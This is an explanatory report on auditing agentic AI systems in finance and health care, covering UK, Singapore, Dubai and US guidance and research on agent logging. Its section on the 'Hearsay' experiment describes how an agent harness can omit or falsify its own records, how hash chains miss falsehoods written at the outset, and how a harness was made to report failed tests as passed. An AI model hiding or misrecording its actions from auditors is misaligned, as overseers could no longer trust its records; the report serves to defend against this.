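The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms treat their customers. *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out what the FCA expects of these firms and of technology companies and social media platforms that want to offer agents in finance.

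A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy one. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. Reading logs once a month would not meet the last expectation. If the income agent began sending whole bank statements to the wrong vendor, the lender would need to notice and stop it while it was still running.

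Albu doesn't mention logs or messages between agents in this account of the statement. The FCA's wider work may come closest to addressing internal channels in its Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* summarises the relevant point as a need for controls around both the model and the system in which it operates. Messages between a lender's agents are part of that system, even if every model in it has passed its own tests.

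The FCA's rulebook requires firms to keep orderly records, sufficient for the FCA to check whether they are complying. A lender that kept only its decision letters would struggle to show that it had understood and controlled the agents that produced them.

Investment firms must also keep electronic communications about dealing in investments, generally for five years. This rule covers only messages on equipment that the firm provides to, or permits for, "an employee or contractor". An agent is neither, so the argument for keeping its messages as communications is weaker than under the US brokers' rule. The general record-keeping duty has no such limit.

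Senior managers have a personal reason to want good logs. The FCA can discipline a senior manager for a breach in the part of the business they run if they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The FCA has to prove this, but a manager can answer its case more easily with records of what the agents did, who reviewed it and what changed afterwards.

When a vendor runs one of the agents, the firm needs access to that vendor's records too. For important outsourced functions, FCA rules require many firms to secure effective access to the relevant data for themselves, their auditors and the regulator. This gives firms stronger rights than HIPAA's mandatory contract terms give a US hospital, but those rights are of little use if the vendor never recorded the messages.

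### Good outcomes and invisible leaks

The FCA relies heavily on the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial goals. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that existing requirements also cover governance, monitoring customer outcomes and putting problems right.

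Monitoring outcomes would help the lender find the overtime error. If people with irregular pay were refused unusually often, or won an unusual number of complaints, the lender would have a reason to examine the income agent's work. Monitoring outcomes would do much less to reveal unneeded data in messages between agents, because sending a customer's payslip to an agent that didn't need it would not normally change the result.

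In October the FCA published practical examples of good and poor practice that it had seen in its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing programmes (*AI in financial services*, 2026). The examples cover three areas, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Record-keeping isn't one of the three, but a firm can hardly demonstrate good governance without records. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove how they meet the FCA's expectations.

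The FCA also identified a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. For an auditor, one form of that risk is that the agents' supplier holds the only copy of their logs. If the supplier's service failed, the firm could lose those logs just when it needed them to find out which customers were affected.

Examples of poor practice are not rules, but firms have reason to take them seriously. Lawyers expect the FCA to use both supervision and enforcement against AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone says that insurers use AI throughout their business and will need different controls for different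 uses. An agent that summarises a policy for staff doesn't need the same records as one that rejects a claim.

### When the customer has an agent too

The lender's agents may soon receive applications from agents that work for customers. On 30 October 2026 Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement on these "personal AI agents" through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to them. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a follow-up letter to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

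The FCA asks regulated firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept agent-ordered payments at all. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

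The FCA advises consumers that they can set those limits by approving each transaction or by letting the agent act within limits fixed beforehand. The second approach needs a better record. If a customer allows an agent to apply for loans of up to £5,000 and it applies for £8,000, the lender can't tell whether the agent exceeded its authority unless the lender received and kept the limit along with the application.

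In April the DRCF (2026) published lessons from its discussions with companies, including a proposal that an agent's permission should expire when its job is done. Permission to find a mortgage, for example, would end when the customer has secured one. A firm that adopted this would have to log when each permission began and ended, and check the log before acting on a later instruction.

Customers' agents can also share too much data. If the lender asks for three months of bank transactions and the customer's agent sends three years, the lender must decide whether to delete the extra data. The simplest safeguard is a filter that removes the excess before the lender's agents can read it or copy it into shared memory.

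British regulators have recognised communication between agents as something to examine. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 paper that sets no policy, divides an agentic system into layers and places "individual AI agents and their methods of communication" in the first. This definition creates no duty to log those communications, but a firm that described its system to a regulator without mentioning them would omit part of what the regulators mean by an agentic system.

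### British data protection

The data protection regulator, the ICO, has the clearest legal basis for asking about internal messages. Britain kept the GDPR's main principles after leaving the EU, so data minimisation covers those messages in Britain too.

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agentic AI in its series on emerging technology. The ICO said organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop, deploy or integrate agents. The risks it identified include purposes so broad that an agent could use almost any data, agents that process more data than their task needs, and supply chains in which it is unclear which company is responsible. It also warned that complicated data flows can make it harder for people to exercise their rights. The report is exploratory and creates no duties, but these risks correspond to existing duties that the ICO can enforce with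 fines.

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk. The assessment must systematically describe the processing and explain why it is necessary and proportionate. For the hospital's agents, a description useful to an auditor would list what the records agent may send to the coordinating agent and what may then go to the vendor.

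The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave British organisations more freedom to make important decisions without human involvement, but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data. People must still be able to learn about these automated decisions, comment on them, contest them and have a human intervene. A reviewer who has only the final letter can do little for an applicant. To reconsider the refusal caused by the missing overtime, they would need the income agent's report or enough of the original payslips to redo the calculation.

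### British hospitals

A British hospital must also follow rules and principles specific to health care. The Caldicott Principles, which guide the use of confidential information in the NHS, call for using the minimum necessary and limiting access to people who need it. Under the principles, the duty to share information for a patient's care can matter as much as the duty to protect it.

NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes covers simpler software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It expects clinicians to check the draft before using it, which is output-level review. This check lets a doctor correct a wrong dose, but would not show that the software had also sent the transcript to a billing agent. The guidance also tells organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment, in which they should identify any such transfer.

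The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosis or guiding treatment. NHS England warns in its guidance that scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to qualify as medical devices. An agent that only books appointments usually would not.

Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their products in use and to investigate and report serious incidents. Suppose one agent leaves a blood thinner out of a patient's history, and a second agent then recommends a dangerous dose of another drug. The harm appears in the second agent's output, but the maker can't find the cause without the first agent's message. The MHRA's rules don't require a log of messages between agents, so the maker and the hospital should agree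 in advance on who will keep one.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They cover all financial institutions and expressly include generative AI and agents. MAS invited comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the guidelines. Any final version may differ.

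Under the proposal, an institution would identify where it uses AI and keep an inventory. It would assess each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, then apply proportionate controls, such as human oversight, testing, monitoring and checks on third parties. The lender's letter agent might have modest impact, while the system that decides who gets a loan would rank high on all three measures. Traceability would therefore come mostly from documentation and monitoring, and the institution would decide how much detail each use needs.

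MAS guidelines are not legally binding, and breaking them is not an offence. But MAS may consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk, so banks have more reason to follow them than they would an ordinary code of good practice.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is voluntary and covers every industry. It comes closer to addressing the problem of internal channels, since it describes how several agents can work together and recommends testing them both together and individually. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

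Monitoring based on the framework's advice would still miss some of the problems described earlier. The framework suggests deciding what to log according to the purpose of the monitoring, and gives priority to high-risk actions such as updating a database or making a payment. A hospital that logged only updates would miss silent access, which changes nothing. Firms that use the framework with medical or financial records should therefore treat reading sensitive fields as a high-risk action too.

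Singapore's binding duties come from its Personal Data Protection Act. An organisation must notify the data protection authority within three days of deciding that a breach is serious enough to report. Any breach that affects 500 or more people meets that test, and good logs can show whether a breach reached that number.

### Dubai

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates firms in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial zone with its own commercial laws. The DFSA's paper *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), written with a research initiative on financial regulation, is mainly about cyberattacks and recovering from them. The DFSA states that the paper is not guidance, policy or an interpretation of the law, and that its suggested safeguards don't signal any supervisory requirements.

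The paper is still useful because it separates an agent's capability, its access and its "intended authority". The lender's income agent may be able to analyse investments and have access to the customer's investment account, although the lender intended it only to check a salary. An access log that omitted the agent's task would not show whether it had exceeded its intended authority.

The chapter on authority groups the controls over agents into five connected areas, then covers human roles and evidence of control. In a foreword, Bryan Zhang, a co-founder of the research initiative, says the test is whether a firm controls "intended outcomes" as well as permitted actions. The difference matters when several agents work together, because each can stay within its permissions while they jointly produce a result nobody wanted. For example, if a records agent may read a chart and a coordinating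 agent may message a vendor, together they can send the vendor the whole chart without either triggering an access alert.

Zhang also warns that different direct suppliers can all depend on the same models, infrastructure or identity services without this being apparent. For example, a bank may buy agents from three vendors that all use a model hosted by one company. An auditor who reviewed only the three vendor contracts would miss that this company receives all the customer data.

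Protecting logs also helps a firm recover from an attack. Under the paper's definition, a firm that has restored service has not recovered until it can again trust its identities, systems, data and transaction records. If an attacker had altered the agents' logs, the bank could restart the agents within an hour and still not know which of the day's payments were genuine.

Firms in the zone do have a binding rule on autonomous systems, but it comes from data protection law and a regulator other than the DFSA. Regulation 10 of the zone's data protection regulations, in effect since 2023, requires that people be told when such a system processes their personal data, and that the system's design follow principles including transparency, security and accountability. Firms therefore need evidence for that regulator whether or not they follow the DFSA's paper.

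### Would detailed logging rules work better?

The FCA has no plans for extra AI regulations. It argues that principles let firms adapt as technology changes, which "detailed and prescriptive rules" would not. The speed of that change supports the argument, as developers had released more than 20 frontier models since work on the FCA's *The Mills Review* began in late 2025, according to its foreword. A rule that listed the log fields for one design of agent might be out of date before firms had built the software to comply. The EU chose to require automatic logging but has already postponed the duty, partly because the technical standards were late.

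Detailed rules can also lead firms to focus on the wrong records. A bank could log every event on a regulator's list and still have no copy of the message that caused a bad decision, because the regulator wrote the list with intrusions in mind.

Firms complain mainly that they can't tell in advance what will satisfy a principle. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes that firms have found it hard to see how the existing framework applies to AI in new situations. Early in 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The number of regulators adds to the difficulty. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, counted five bodies that had published material on AI in British finance within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

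Yet the industry hasn't asked for a detailed rulebook. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and payment firms, acknowledged uncertainty about how existing principles would apply to agents, but opposed new regulation and premature guidance. TheCityUK, another industry group, asked for targeted clarification of the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers, but its members disagreed about whether the FCA should add more examples. Companies that spoke to the DRCF wanted duties to increase with an agent's autonomy and the risk of its particular use.

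These positions conflict somewhat, because guidance precise enough to reassure a firm tends to become a rule in practice. Large firms may also prefer flexibility because they can afford the lawyers and engineers needed to use it. The DRCF heard that small companies and sole traders especially need clearer guidance on data protection.

Logging more personal data than the law requires doesn't protect a firm the way exceeding requirements can in many other areas of compliance. A lender that stores every message in full may have the evidence the FCA wants, but it also has a large new store of payslips and bank transactions that the ICO could call excessive. The lack of guidance on how much to log is therefore a bigger problem for firms than a similar gap would be on, say, staff training.

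Human approval won't remove the need for a clearer standard. Pinsent Masons quotes a speech from before the Mills Review that conceded that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person is unlikely to be able to approve every action. The companies in the DRCF's discussions similarly said that agents act faster than current governance can review them. They suggested releasing new abilities in steps and monitoring them as they run. When people review fewer actions in advance, supervisors have to rely more on records afterwards.

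The FCA could be more specific without changing its approach by describing what good logs should make possible. New York's cybersecurity regulation does this for payments by requiring firms to be able to reconstruct material transactions, without prescribing a format. A British equivalent for lending might require lenders to be able to show, for any refused application, which agents received which information about the applicant and what each passed on. A lender could test this itself by trying to reconstruct ten old refusals. Any failures would show which records were missing before a customer or the FCA asked for them.

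## The Hearsay experiment: whether an agent's own log can be trusted

A channel-level audit needs a complete and accurate log. In most agentic systems, the program that runs the agent, called a harness, also writes its log. The harness passes messages to the language model, carries out the tool calls that the model requests and records both. If the harness leaves a call out of the log, through a bug or because someone has altered the program, an auditor who has only that log may never learn about the call.

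*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present at an agent's run could check the record of it. It calls a record "hearsay" if the harness wrote all of it, because an auditor then has nothing to compare it with.

### What existing frameworks record

The researchers first had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The model had to quote a file and line for every verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an audit log to which the software could only add entries. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. Two people checked some of the researchers' other findings about these frameworks, but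 not this one.

This matters more because harnesses do not always keep faithful records. Dai and colleagues ran the released version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, with GPT-5.5. In 19 of 28 runs, its records omitted tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent accepts only one call at a time. When the model sent several together, the harness rejected the whole reply and prompted the model for a single call, but it saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

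The refused calls never ran, so the records left out attempts but no completed actions. A privacy audit needs the attempts too. A hospital would want to know if a records agent had asked for a Social Security number it had no reason to see, even if the software refused the request.

The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. These records looked as orderly as the rest, so an auditor could not have picked them out by reading.

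### Why a tamper-evident log can still be false

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain, which works as follows.

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone changes a single character of the entry.
2. It copies that code into the second entry, then calculates a hash of the second entry with the copied code included.
3. It does the same for every later entry. The hash of entry *i* is therefore *h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *e*ᵢ is the text of the entry and H is the hash function.
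4. An auditor later recalculates all the hashes. If someone has edited entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41.

A person who controls the whole log could edit entry 40 and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this, the software regularly sends the latest hash to a place that person can't alter, such as a public timestamping service.

These steps detect only changes made to an entry after the software has written it. Suppose a records agent retrieves a patient's Social Security number, but the harness writes "retrieved laboratory results". The harness calculates the hash from the false text, and the auditor's calculation gives the same hash because nobody has changed the entry since. If the harness writes nothing, the chain links the previous recorded event to the next one without a gap. A digital signature has the same weakness, since it proves which program signed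 the entry but not that the entry is accurate.

Dai and colleagues confirmed this with Aider, another coding harness. They added a hash chain to Aider and made it write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, Aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check as intact.

A hash chain would still reveal that an employee had deleted entries after a patient complained, but it can't detect entries that the harness recorded incorrectly in the first place.

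### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Three language models read the records and answered questions about each run. Depending on the model, they correctly named the fault the coding agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. When they had only the finished code, they named it in at most 17%.

The readers were much worse at noticing that a record was false. The researchers removed, rewrote or added one item in each of 115 records, and gave readers the original and the altered copy in separate sessions. Twenty people did the same task, with three reading each copy.

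| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | – | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the false records, but also two in five of the accurate ones. Claude was the most useful reader, but even its rates would be hard to work with. If 10 of a hospital's 1,000 records were false, a reader with Claude's rates would flag about five of them, along with about 50 accurate ones.

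Before using these alterations, the researchers checked that a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it. Readers would presumably catch more of any less careful alterations.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own account. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark the ones that rested on something other than that account. Gemini marked about 96% of its passages as independent, but the correct figure was 41%. Claude marked about 87%, and the correct figure was 69%. An auditor who uses a language model to review logs therefore shouldn't rely on the model's assurance that the logs support its conclusions.

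### Comparing the record with an independent log

Dai and colleagues then added a second log that the harness could not write to. A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer it runs on, so they recorded both. One program between the harness and the model saved every request and reply, and another logged each process that started and each file that changed.

An automatic comparison of the two records then classed anything found only in the independent log as an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record as an addition or a rewritten passage.

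In the fairest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Its checks for additions and rewritten passages raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Its check for omissions flagged some of those records, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them.

In an earlier test, which used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most were flagged because the last result from a tool never goes back to the model, so the log of the model's traffic doesn't contain it. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, the comparison flagged only one clean record. A hospital should expect to tune the exceptions in a similar way for each product it uses.

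The comparison also relies on the independent log being accurate. If the hospital's own technicians could edit it, it would prove little in a dispute with the hospital. Records kept by the company that hosts the model can provide a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the final test, and every one matched their log exactly. A hospital that forbids its provider to keep any data, as it may have good reason to do, cannot make this check.

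A harness could also give the model the same false information it writes in its record, and the log of the model's traffic would then match the record. The researchers tested this by making a harness report failed software tests as passed. The computer's process log exposed all 11 cases because it had recorded the failures.

### From coding tasks to hospitals and lenders

These results all come from five harnesses attempting 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. None of the tasks involved medical or financial records, and the experiment did not examine messages between agents, so the 64 of 66 figure is not an estimate of what a hospital would find.

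The principle should also apply to hospitals, because their agents have to contact a model and act on other systems too. In some ways a hospital is better placed than the researchers were, because its health-record database already logs each search, and a separate program usually writes that log. If the database shows 12 searches by the records agent and the agent's own log shows 11, the hospital knows that the agent's log is incomplete. A lender could compare its agent's log with the credit bureau's list of requests in the same way.

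Neither source covers the messages agents send each other. To check those messages independently, the hospital would need to route them through a gateway, a separate program that records each message before passing it on. The hospital could place a gateway between its coordinating agent and the vendor's criteria agent, but it still could not independently check what happens inside the vendor's system.

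### Other designs and their costs

A check before each tool call can produce a log as a by-product. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Aegis that examines each call, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and adds a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were under about 23 milliseconds, which nobody would notice when a language model takes seconds to reply. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which would matter more in a busy clinic.

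Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their scale of log integrity. The Aider experiment suggests that the scale is incomplete, because a signed log can be false when it is written. Aegis provides independent evidence only if the harness can't reach the tools by another route or change what Aegis receives. Its records identify the agent that made a call, but not always the chain of instructions behind it. The evidence comes from tools that the researchers built themselves.

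*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured the overhead of tamper evidence more closely. Its system took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At that size, 100,000 events fill about 51 megabytes. Two companies in a dispute could avoid having to trust each other's servers by publishing the hashes of those events on a low-cost blockchain, which would cost about $2.30 at the prices the paper assumed.

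The structured log was also easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant. A search of the corresponding field in the structured log returned only the relevant one. But the recorder doesn't guarantee a complete log, since an action that bypasses it leaves no entry.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the accounting rule that nobody should approve their own payments. One component proposes an action, a second approves it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the log. The full system wrongly refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks.

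Jing also found that, even without falsification, a log can lose entries when several programs write to it at once. The log lost 9.7% of its entries with two programs writing, 21.9% with four and 31.3% with eight. If the four agents of the lender in the earlier example shared a log like this, more than a fifth of its entries could vanish without any error message. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Any firm can test a log before relying on it by having its agents write a known number of entries at the same time and then counting them.

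By these measurements, the time logging takes is a weak reason not to keep good logs. Storage is a bigger obstacle. The independent log in the Hearsay experiment needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and in practice it took 2.78 times. Extra copies of patient records also create a privacy problem.

### What NIST has published

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, is working on how to identify agents and record what they do. So far it has published questions and advice but no requirements. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie those actions to a person's approval. They also proposed studying how to trace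 the data that agents receive. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that people often let agents log in as them. It said this is a particular problem for financial transactions and the sharing of health information, because nobody can show afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The next post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

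Separate identities also make two logs comparable, because the hospital can then tell which database searches ought to appear in the agents' own log.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. Its ten voluntary practices include securing the monitoring software and collecting and retaining evidence. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

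NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) plans a practical guide with worked examples, which would be more useful to a hospital. The centre is still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### A full log is a second store of sensitive records

The main objection to channel-level audits, raised earlier, is that a full log is another copy of sensitive data. An independent log adds one more, so text an agent reads once may end up in the agent's log, the independent log and the model provider's files. Logs can also hold passwords, and NIST notes that access keys are often left unprotected in them.

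Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data minimisation and list possible remedies. Each remedy deprives an investigator of different information, and they have not established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit.

| Remedy | What an investigator can still find out | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Store a reference to the source record | Which record and field the agent used | Needs access to the source, which may have changed |
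| Mask the values | That a certain type of data passed through | Can't tell whether the value was correct, or whose it was |
| Encrypt the full text | Everything, once someone supplies the key | Can't search the text, and loses it all if the key is lost |
| Restrict who can read the log | Everything, after getting permission | Time, and dependence on whoever grants permission |
| Delete the full text early | Everything, for a short period | The evidence for any problem that surfaces later |

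Logging a reference instead of a value works well for data that agents copy, but badly for data they create. In the earlier loan example, the income agent left out the applicant's overtime and reported $3,800 a month. A reference to the payslips would lead an investigator to the right documents, but not to the wrong figure, which existed only in the agent's message. A lender should therefore log the values its agents calculate, even if it logs only references for the rest. The source also needs to keep old versions, or the investigator may see a payslip that the customer corrected a week later instead of the one the agent read.

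Masking can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues show that nobody can tell from a log whether an agent complied with a rule if the log omits a field the rule depends on, however many other events it contains. For example, if the log shows only "[member number]" in a message to the insurer, a reader can't tell whether the agent sent another patient's number. Masking also depends on software that recognises sensitive data, and the scanners that Ogundoyin and Ikram tested missed most of the information that was sensitive because of its meaning.

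A hospital can recover some of what masking hides by storing a hash of each value. Two entries with the same hash contain the same member number, so an investigator can detect a mismatch without seeing either number. The hospital needs a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and has to store that key away from the log. An ordinary hash isn't safe because there are fewer than a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a computer can hash them all and find the one that matches.

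Keyed hashes might also reduce the copying that an independent log involves. If the harness and the gateway each stored only a keyed hash of every message, an auditor could compare the two lists without reading any messages. This would work only if both programs hashed exactly the same text. Dai and colleagues compared full text, so their detection rates don't apply to this method.

Encryption preserves the most evidence. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the permanent log holds only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time, while the full content is encrypted and stored elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so an investigator who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys without being able to read the other 997. However, the investigator must choose those three using only the basic details. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through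 a court order, can read every event in it.

The design also offers a way to erase data from a log that nobody may edit. Destroying the encryption key makes the encrypted text unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying one event's key doesn't erase the event, because the system can regenerate that key from the batch key. By the same logic, it can regenerate the batch key from its master key, so a hospital would have to change how the system creates keys before it could promise a patient that erasure was final. The researchers don't claim that this erasure satisfies the GDPR.

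Restricting access hinders investigators the least, but it also does the least for minimisation, since the second copy still exists and a thief may get past the restrictions. Early deletion does the most for minimisation but makes investigation hardest. If Montefiore had deleted detailed logs after 90 days, they would have been gone long before the police told it about the theft. The hospital also can't delete logs early where the law sets a minimum retention period.

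None of the five is enough alone, but they work well together. For example, a hospital could keep a small entry for every event, with sensitive values left out. It could also keep encrypted full copies for a shorter time, but only for the channels where content matters most, such as messages to vendors.

### A sample log entry

The constructed entry below follows that approach. Most of its fields come from the Agent Flight Recorder, which records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, its effects, and where the data, software and instructions came from. The task and purpose fields come from the health care log format described earlier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* is the source for the limits of what the person delegated, which are included so that someone can later check whether the agent stayed within them.

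In this example, the hospital's coordinating agent asks the vendor's criteria agent whether a patient qualifies for a scan.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and time | PA-5520, event 7; 3 December 2026, 14:15:02 UTC |
| Written by | Hospital gateway |
| Sender | Coordinating agent 02, working for staff member 7731 |
| Recipient | Criteria agent, run by the vendor |
| Task and purpose | Prior authorisation for a lower-back scan; payment |
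| Patient | Keyed hash 9f2c… |
| Data permitted | Diagnosis, procedure, weeks of treatment |
| Data detected | Diagnosis, procedure, weeks of treatment, Social Security number |
| Values | Masked; keyed hash of each stored separately |
| Approval | Signed order 88104, covering this request only |
| Policy check | Rule set 12; allowed |
| Result | Delivered; reply recorded as event 8 |
| Prompted by | Event 6, report from the records agent |
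| Software | Versions of the agent, the model and the gateway |
| Full text | Encrypted; key held by the privacy office; deletion due 3 March 2027 |
| Previous entry | Hash 41d7… |

An auditor can see from this entry that the message contained a Social Security number the task didn't require, and that the policy check let the message through. The entry doesn't include the number itself. The auditor can follow event 6 back to find out whether the records agent supplied the number, and ask the privacy office for the key if the wording of the message matters.

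The second row affects how far the other rows can be trusted. If the coordinating agent's own harness had written the entry, the list of detected data would be only as reliable as that harness. Because the gateway wrote it, the hospital can compare it with the harness's record of the same event. The gateway can also make mistakes, most likely by missing sensitive information in a free-text note, so the hospital should occasionally have someone decrypt a sample of messages and check them against the entries.

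## The same two workflows under each set of rules

Personal data passes through all seven channels in both the hospital's scan request and the lender's loan decision. Different rules apply at different steps, and at several steps the law limits what an agent may pass on but does not clearly require anyone to log what was passed on.

The tables below follow one request through each workflow. The hospital runs every agent except the vendor's criteria agent. The lender is a US non-bank company with a New York licence, and it runs all four of its agents itself. The entries for the GDPR and the AI Act show what would apply to a similar organisation in the EU. The UK GDPR leads to much the same answers.

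- **Explicit:** the rule's text states the duty.
- **Reasonable:** the duty follows from a sensible reading of more general wording.
- **Disputed:** both answers are defensible, and no court or regulator has settled the question.
- **Silent:** the rule contains no such duty.

### The hospital's request

| Step and channel | Must the hospital log it? | Must someone review the log? | Does the law limit the data? |
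|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent searches the database (tool input and output) | HIPAA: reasonable. GDPR: reasonable | HIPAA: explicit. GDPR: explicit |
| Records agent reports to the coordinating agent (inter-agent message) | HIPAA: disputed. GDPR: disputed | HIPAA: explicit, if a log exists. GDPR: disputed | HIPAA: explicit, but by job role. GDPR: disputed for each agent |
| Coordinating agent saves a case summary (shared memory) | HIPAA: disputed. GDPR: disputed | HIPAA: explicit, if a log exists. GDPR: disputed | HIPAA: explicit, but by job role. GDPR: explicit, including storage time |
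| Coordinating agent sends the case to the vendor's criteria agent (inter-agent message) | HIPAA: reasonable. GDPR: reasonable | HIPAA: explicit, if a log exists. GDPR: disputed | HIPAA: explicit. GDPR: explicit |
| Submission tool sends the request to the insurer (tool input, final output) | HIPAA: reasonable. GDPR: reasonable | HIPAA: explicit, if a log exists. GDPR: disputed | HIPAA: explicit. GDPR: explicit |
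| Copies remain with the hospital (stored files, system logs) | HIPAA: reasonable, for access to them. GDPR: reasonable | HIPAA: explicit, if a log exists. GDPR: disputed | HIPAA: reasonable. GDPR: explicit |

No entry in the logging column is explicit, because HIPAA requires a mechanism that records activity but lets the hospital decide which events to record, based on its risk analysis. In the EU, the first row will become explicit for patient summaries and electronic prescriptions in March 2029, when record systems must start logging access to them. The AI Act is not in the table because approving a treatment for a private insurer is probably not a high-risk use.

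The limits on data are much firmer. Prior authorisation counts as payment, so the minimum necessary standard covers the records agent's report to the coordinating agent. It is unclear whether anyone must record that report, so a hospital could break the standard at this step and have no evidence of it.

Inside the hospital, the limit depends on job role. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* says that hospitals don't need to review each use individually. When another covered entity requests data, the guidance also lets a hospital rely on that entity's judgement of how much it needs, if that is reasonable. If the insurer requests a date of birth on its form, the hospital can usually supply it. The hospital may similarly rely on a professional on its own staff, or at a business associate, who states that a request is the minimum necessary. A coordinating agent is not a professional, so the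 hospital probably can't rely on the agent's statement that it needs a whole chart.

Many hospitals had no working definition of "necessary" before they had agents. NCVHS's *Recommendation on the HIPAA Minimum Necessary Standard* (2016), a letter from the committee that advises HHS on health data, cites a survey of 306 hospitals and health systems. Fewer than a third had adopted an operating definition of "necessary" or standard protocols for deciding what to disclose. Fewer than half knew what criteria a vendor used when it made disclosures for them. The survey is ten years old, but any hospital still in that position would have no list of permitted fields to check its agents' messages against.

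### The lender's decision

| Step and channel | Must the lender log or keep it? | Must someone review the record? | Does the law limit the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
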